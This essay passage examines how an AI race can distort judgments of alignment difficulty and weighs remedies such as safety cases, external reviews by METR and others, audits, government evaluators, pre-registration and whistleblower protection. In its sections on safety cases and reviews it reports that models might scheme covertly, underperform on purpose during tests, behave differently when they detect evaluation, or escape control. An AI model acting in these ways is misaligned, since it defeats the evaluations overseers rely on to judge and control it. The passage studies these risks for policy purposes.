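The pressure on NASA before the Challenger accident came mainly from its launch schedule. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990, although nine flights in 1985 had already strained it. Managers had promised Congress and their customers a routine, economical service. The commission's recommendations, which NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* reprints, refer to "relentless pressure" to fly more often. There was some foreign competition, since Congress also wanted flight costs to be internationally competitive, but nobody at NASA thought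 a rival was about to win everything.

The Shuttle case is therefore good evidence that an organization can underestimate the danger of its own technology a thousandfold, at least in what it tells the public, but poor evidence that a race causes this. If a launch schedule was enough to cause it, an AI company with a release date and impatient customers might do the same without any rival.

Schedule pressure did not, however, lead every part of the Shuttle program to misjudge danger. Feynman found that the Shuttle's computer software was of the highest quality, and he saw no sign that the people working on it were gradually fooling themselves. A separate group tested the code as a skeptical customer would and treated any error it found as very serious.

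### The argument for a healthy lead

One influential argument for racing to build AI combines fear of a rival with the belief that AI's dangers are manageable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, made this argument in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In passages quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world will be at stake. He calls the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people unsolved but solvable, and warns that things could easily go wrong during an intelligence explosion.

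He argues that the US should build a "healthy lead" so that it can slow down when it matters and "cash in" part of that lead for extra work on alignment. The lead would also let the US negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Whether this works depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment needs two extra months, a leader who is three months ahead can do the work and still finish first. A three-month lead would not cover the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, which is four to eight times as long, or the many years that Lifland expects. A longer lead would help, but the US would have to race harder to get one. Supporters of the plan therefore have an incentive to believe that alignment is only moderately hard. This is not evidence that Aschenbrenner formed his view this way, since he had worked on the problem himself and may have found it promising.

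The leader would also have to use its lead as planned. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed the US government would care about a safety regime, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Companies may be no more reliable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reports that OpenAI broke its promise to give a fifth of its computing power to its superintelligence alignment team, which it disbanded in 2024.

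### What Washington and Beijing have said

American officials have talked much more about winning than about losing control of AI. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, published that July, calls it "imperative" that the US and its allies win. But the plan also proposes research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

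Donald Trump was more confident in September 2026, when the heads of the leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. He insisted that the US was ahead of China and would stay there. According to a New York Times report that Rendall and colleagues cite, he also said that reining in AI took only a smart president.

Trump's remark comes close to a claim that control is easy, but Vance has given a different reason for racing. When an interviewer asked him in May 2025 whether the US might have to pause if AI became dangerous, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too and Americans could end up enslaved to Chinese AI. Someone who reasons like this may take the danger seriously and still refuse to stop, so if he is mistaken, the mistake could be about China rather than about the danger of AI.

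Chinese officials have more often spoken about restraint. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against disorderly competition in AI, saying that a driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. In July, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organization for cooperation on AI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, partly because of its public statements and conduct. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgment that people linked to the US had "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story that China is racing. But they also cite an October 2025 NBC report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

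Such statements are weak evidence of what the Chinese government believes about alignment. A country that is behind has a reason to want everyone to slow down, and it can keep a secret project out of its speeches. But American technology companies have a reason to exaggerate the Chinese threat, because doing so helps them argue against regulation. Rendall and colleagues compare the companies' lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain inflated a foreign danger.

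None of these officials gave an estimate of how likely a powerful AI is to escape control. NASA's managers at least gave a figure that Feynman could compare with the record of earlier rockets. Without such a figure, it is hard to tell whether a government has underestimated how hard alignment is or has never tried to estimate it.

### If falling behind is the greater danger

Fear of losing is sometimes justified. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out the case for it fairly. If an authoritarian state gained a decisive advantage, it might abolish free elections, entrench total control over its population and stay dominant permanently. Even a less ambitious rival with that much power would gravely threaten national security. Slowing down might also improve safety less than it seems, because researchers need advanced systems to study and may need to use them to solve alignment.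 On this view, a careful country that drops out loses influence and gains little safety.

The Manhattan Project gives this case some support. In 1942, a Nazi atomic bomb was a real possibility, and a government that waited for proof might not have had it until the bomb was used. One of Belfield's readers makes this objection, and Belfield largely accepts it. But the scientists were comparing the danger of a German bomb with the danger of igniting the atmosphere, which they had good reason to think was negligible. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent faces a much harder decision.

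Rendall and colleagues reply that a race wouldn't protect the US from the outcome its supporters fear, because China might win. An American lead could also provoke the war it was supposed to prevent. In 1962, the US was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and China might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Even an American victory could empower a dictator at home or leave an unaligned AI in charge.

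This reply is convincing about a race that the US would start, but less so about one that China is already running. If China were determined to build superintelligence, American restraint would not remove the danger of a Chinese victory or of a misaligned Chinese AI. Rendall and colleagues rely on their judgment that China isn't racing yet, and the US should be trying hard to check whether that judgment is right.

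They also recommend that the US share what it learns about alignment, which it could do in either case. During the Cold War, the US told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. It had good reason to help, since an unauthorized Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. A misaligned Chinese AI could be just as dangerous to them. But alignment research might also help China build an AI that works as intended, so Americans have a reason to share it only if they think a Chinese victory, however terrible, would still be better than extinction.

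## What could keep judgments of alignment difficulty accurate during a race?

AI companies could have a separate group judge how hard alignment is, as NASA had a separate group test the Shuttle's software. But this would help only if the problem were motivated reasoning. If the people who rose to the top were already optimists, companies need to pool their estimates with other people's or hold off until they all agree to go ahead. If executives sound calmer than they feel, employees need to be able to contradict them safely.

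### Safety cases

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a developer typically writes one before a major decision such as releasing a model, and an independent party reviews it before it goes to a board or regulator. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The practice has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

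*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines the safety case that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company claims that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. It argues that to cause such harm, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and understand its own situation. It cites tests suggesting that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

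Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that a developer writing a safety case for its own system is engaged in motivated reasoning, because it may be trying to demonstrate safety instead of finding out whether the system is safe. For instance, it might test for hacking ability with tasks that are unlikely to reveal it.

Small errors in judging the parts of a safety case can produce a large error about the whole. Barrett, Fox and colleagues looked at a fragment of a safety case with seven parts, all of which had to hold. To be 95 percent confident in the whole fragment, a developer would need to be 99.3 percent confident in each part. Suppose a company rates each part at 97 percent when 93 would be accurate. No single rating would look like wishful thinking, but the company would give the argument an 81 percent chance of holding when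 the right figure is 60.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose that developers make the strongest case they can while other people try to refute it, which doesn't require the developers to become neutral. The team first attacks its own argument, for example by imagining that it failed and asking why. Colleagues who didn't work on it go next, followed by outsiders, and the team revises the case after each round. The researchers compare this to a trial, in which the biases of the defense and the prosecution roughly cancel out.

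A trial also has an impartial judge, but in an AI company the person who weighs the two sides is usually an executive who wants to release the model. The challengers would also need to report to someone else.

### What reviewers have found

Outside reviewers of a missile defense system discovered that it could launch by accident. Barrett, Fox and colleagues report that someone involved partly credited the reviewers' mindset, since they weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

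Independent review can also fail. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case already assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. BAE Systems, which wrote the case, left many hazards unresolved, and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without properly checking it.

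The six people who reviewed DeepMind's case spent about four person-months trying to show that the system was unsafe. They found that severe harm doesn't require stealth. For example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024 without anyone hiding anything. They also judged that DeepMind's tests were only weak evidence that the model would lack the dangerous abilities in real use, partly because DeepMind hadn't ruled out that the model was underperforming on purpose. They pointed out that aviation and nuclear power never rely on testing the product alone, but also examine the organization that makes it.

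Stephen Barrett worked on both papers, so the judgment that the review was worthwhile comes from someone who had already recommended such reviews. But anyone can check the CrowdStrike example. It is less clear whether the review affected a decision, because the reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case when it released the model.

The evaluation group METR has had much better access to Anthropic. In its first review, METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by two Claude models was low, but thought some of the company's conclusions might be overconfident. Anthropic revised its report during the review. METR (2026) reviewed a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and again agreed about the overall risk, but noted minor misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed and warned that the model might behave differently when it detected a test.

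METR was harsher about Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

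These reviews improved the arguments more than they changed the conclusions. Part of METR's confidence in Opus 4.6 also came from weeks of public use without a major incident. Reviewers couldn't wait for such evidence about a model that might escape control on its first day.

### Who pays the reviewer, and what the reviewer knows

A reviewer who depends on the company may be no more objective than its staff. Good evidence on this comes from Gujarat, India, where factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories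 polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

Current plans for AI audits offer less independence. The six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the audits to be finished. Anthropic has pitched Congress a draft bill that would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*). Under that rule, an evaluator could still expect to lose next year's contract after a harsh report.

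Outside reviewers may also know too little. For its review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR needed the unredacted text, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The DeepMind reviewers had little contact with the company and spent much of their time working out things it could have told them.

Having no stake in the race doesn't make up for a lack of expertise. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3 percent chance by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both estimates were far too low, but the superforecasters' estimate was further off.

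Reviewers may also have a reason to exaggerate danger. People whose job is to find flaws will find some, and an organization that raises money to prevent disasters benefits when disaster looks likely. METR has accepted Anthropic's conclusion even when it found the company's evidence inadequate, which is some evidence against this worry, but METR also needs Anthropic's cooperation, which could make it more lenient. Recording how often each reviewer's objections turn out to be right would partly address the problem, since a reviewer who always objects would lose influence.

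### Government evaluators

Government evaluators wouldn't depend on AI companies for their pay. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The table is based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Bill | Who would test models | Main requirement | Status |
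|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards before internal or public use | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before releasing a model | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat; the Republican who co-led the original isn't formally on it |

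The SAFE AI Act would do the most to move the judgment away from people with a stake in the company. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, complained that companies "write their own rules" (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Testing before internal use matters because companies often use their best models for weeks or months before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it.

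Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, although the government could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, the evaluators would probably begin work in the summer of 2028. Amodei's warning about a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet concerned the 6 to 12 months after September 2026.

The evaluators would also need enough staff to keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that model reviews by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be only as strong as the center's capacity. But with roughly five leading labs to assess, the institute thinks a government team could be faster and more independent than private assessors.

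An evaluator who is independent of the companies can still face pressure from the race, because a government that considers it "imperative" to beat China has its own reason to want to hear that a model is safe. She would be better protected if politicians couldn't dismiss her for an unwelcome finding, and if she had to publish her estimate before anyone decided whether to release the model.

### Deciding beforehand what would count as bad news

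A company can set its own limits before it sees any results. Suppose it has five defensible ways to score a test, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of passing a model that should fail. If the company chooses one in advance, the bad model passes 30 percent of the time. If it chooses afterwards, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one method passes the model.

Medicine provides some evidence that committing in advance works. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), looked at large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit on their main measure. After 2000, when researchers registered their trials in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, since existing treatments had also improved, which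 made them harder to beat.

California and New York already require AI developers to publish safety plans and follow them. But Delaney and colleagues point out that the laws set no minimum standard for these plans, so a company can choose in advance a threshold it expects to pass. It can also rewrite the threshold later, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

Forecasts that someone later scores leave less room for underestimating how hard alignment is, and people can learn to make better ones. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Welton Chang and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training in probability and common biases improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent in a four-year forecasting tournament. However, those forecasters didn't stand to gain or lose a fortune depending on the answers, and most of their questions concerned world events that resolved within months.

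Considering the opposite view had a larger effect in the lawsuit experiments. Babcock and Loewenstein report that when students listed the weaknesses of their own side's case before negotiating, the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 percent. Telling students about the bias didn't help, because they expected it to affect the other side. An AI executive who reads about motivated reasoning may likewise attribute it to her competitors. Listing reasons alignment might be hard could help her less than listing weaknesses helped the students, because the leaders of several AI companies have publicly given those reasons for years.

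### Pooling estimates

None of this would stop an honest optimist from going ahead first. In the earlier example of five companies, where the true risk is 30 percent and the acceptable limit is 20 percent, at least one goes ahead 58 percent of the time. If they agreed to act on the average of their estimates, they would release only about 1 percent of the time, and if all five had to approve, they would almost never release.

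Requiring unanimity can block acceptable releases. Suppose the true risk is 10 percent, which all five would accept. At least one of them will still overestimate it enough to block the release 58 percent of the time, whereas averaging their estimates would allow the release 99 percent of the time. Averaging therefore seems better when wrongly blocking a release is about as bad as wrongly allowing one. The case for letting one doubter stop everyone is much stronger when wrongly allowing a release could cause human extinction.

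Pooling the companies' risk estimates helps only if their errors differ. If the true risk is 30 percent but all five companies recruit people whose estimates center on 18 percent, the average will fall below 20 percent about two thirds of the time. To correct this bias, the pool would have to include people who turned down jobs at AI companies or quit them.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried a cheaper pool of 50 copies of a small language model, playing different experts. The copies gave estimates, saw a summary of one another's answers and revised their own over up to five rounds. On 100 questions with known outcomes, their pooled probabilities matched the outcomes better than those from the forecasting site Metaculus. But copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, so their agreement about alignment would be weak evidence that they were right.

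### Letting employees contradict the company

If executives already know that alignment is hard but say otherwise, better estimates won't help the public unless someone reveals them. Employees who do this take a considerable risk. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large American frauds in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, where the law often lets whistleblowers share in the money the government recovers, and 14 percent elsewhere. Rewards for whistleblowers may therefore matter as much as protection from retaliation.

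California's AI law, SB 53, forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. A researcher who trains models might not be covered, and a general belief that alignment is much harder than the chief executive says might not count as a specific danger. Jacob Coxon's warning when he left Anthropic was largely a general belief of this kind.

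A regulator could anonymously survey staff at AI companies, asking each how likely a disaster would be at a stated level of precautions. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's survey suggest the regulator would need a large sample and carefully neutral questions. Staff could still exaggerate or hold back, but they could answer honestly without resigning.

### What accurate judgment leaves unsolved

In the basic race model, two teams that both think the danger is four fifths of its true size run a 75 percent risk of disaster. If a reviewer corrects one team's estimate, the risk falls to 59 percent. That team's true expected payoff rises from about 0.13 to 0.19, so the review is in its own interest, although its optimistic rival gains more. Correcting the rival's estimate too lowers the risk to 50 percent and gives each team an expected payoff of 0.25.

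Better judgment cannot help further in this race, because both teams now judge the difficulty correctly and each would still lose by being more careful alone. Accurate information can even make matters worse. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that learn safety research is very slow may stop pacing themselves and race.

Accurate beliefs help more when racers are close to preferring restraint, because learning that the danger is greater than they thought can then make an agreement to slow down possible. Even then, each racer will slow down only if it expects the other to, so they also need a way to see each other's progress. If racing is each racer's best choice whatever its rival does, they need a common rule on speed or a way to share the prize.
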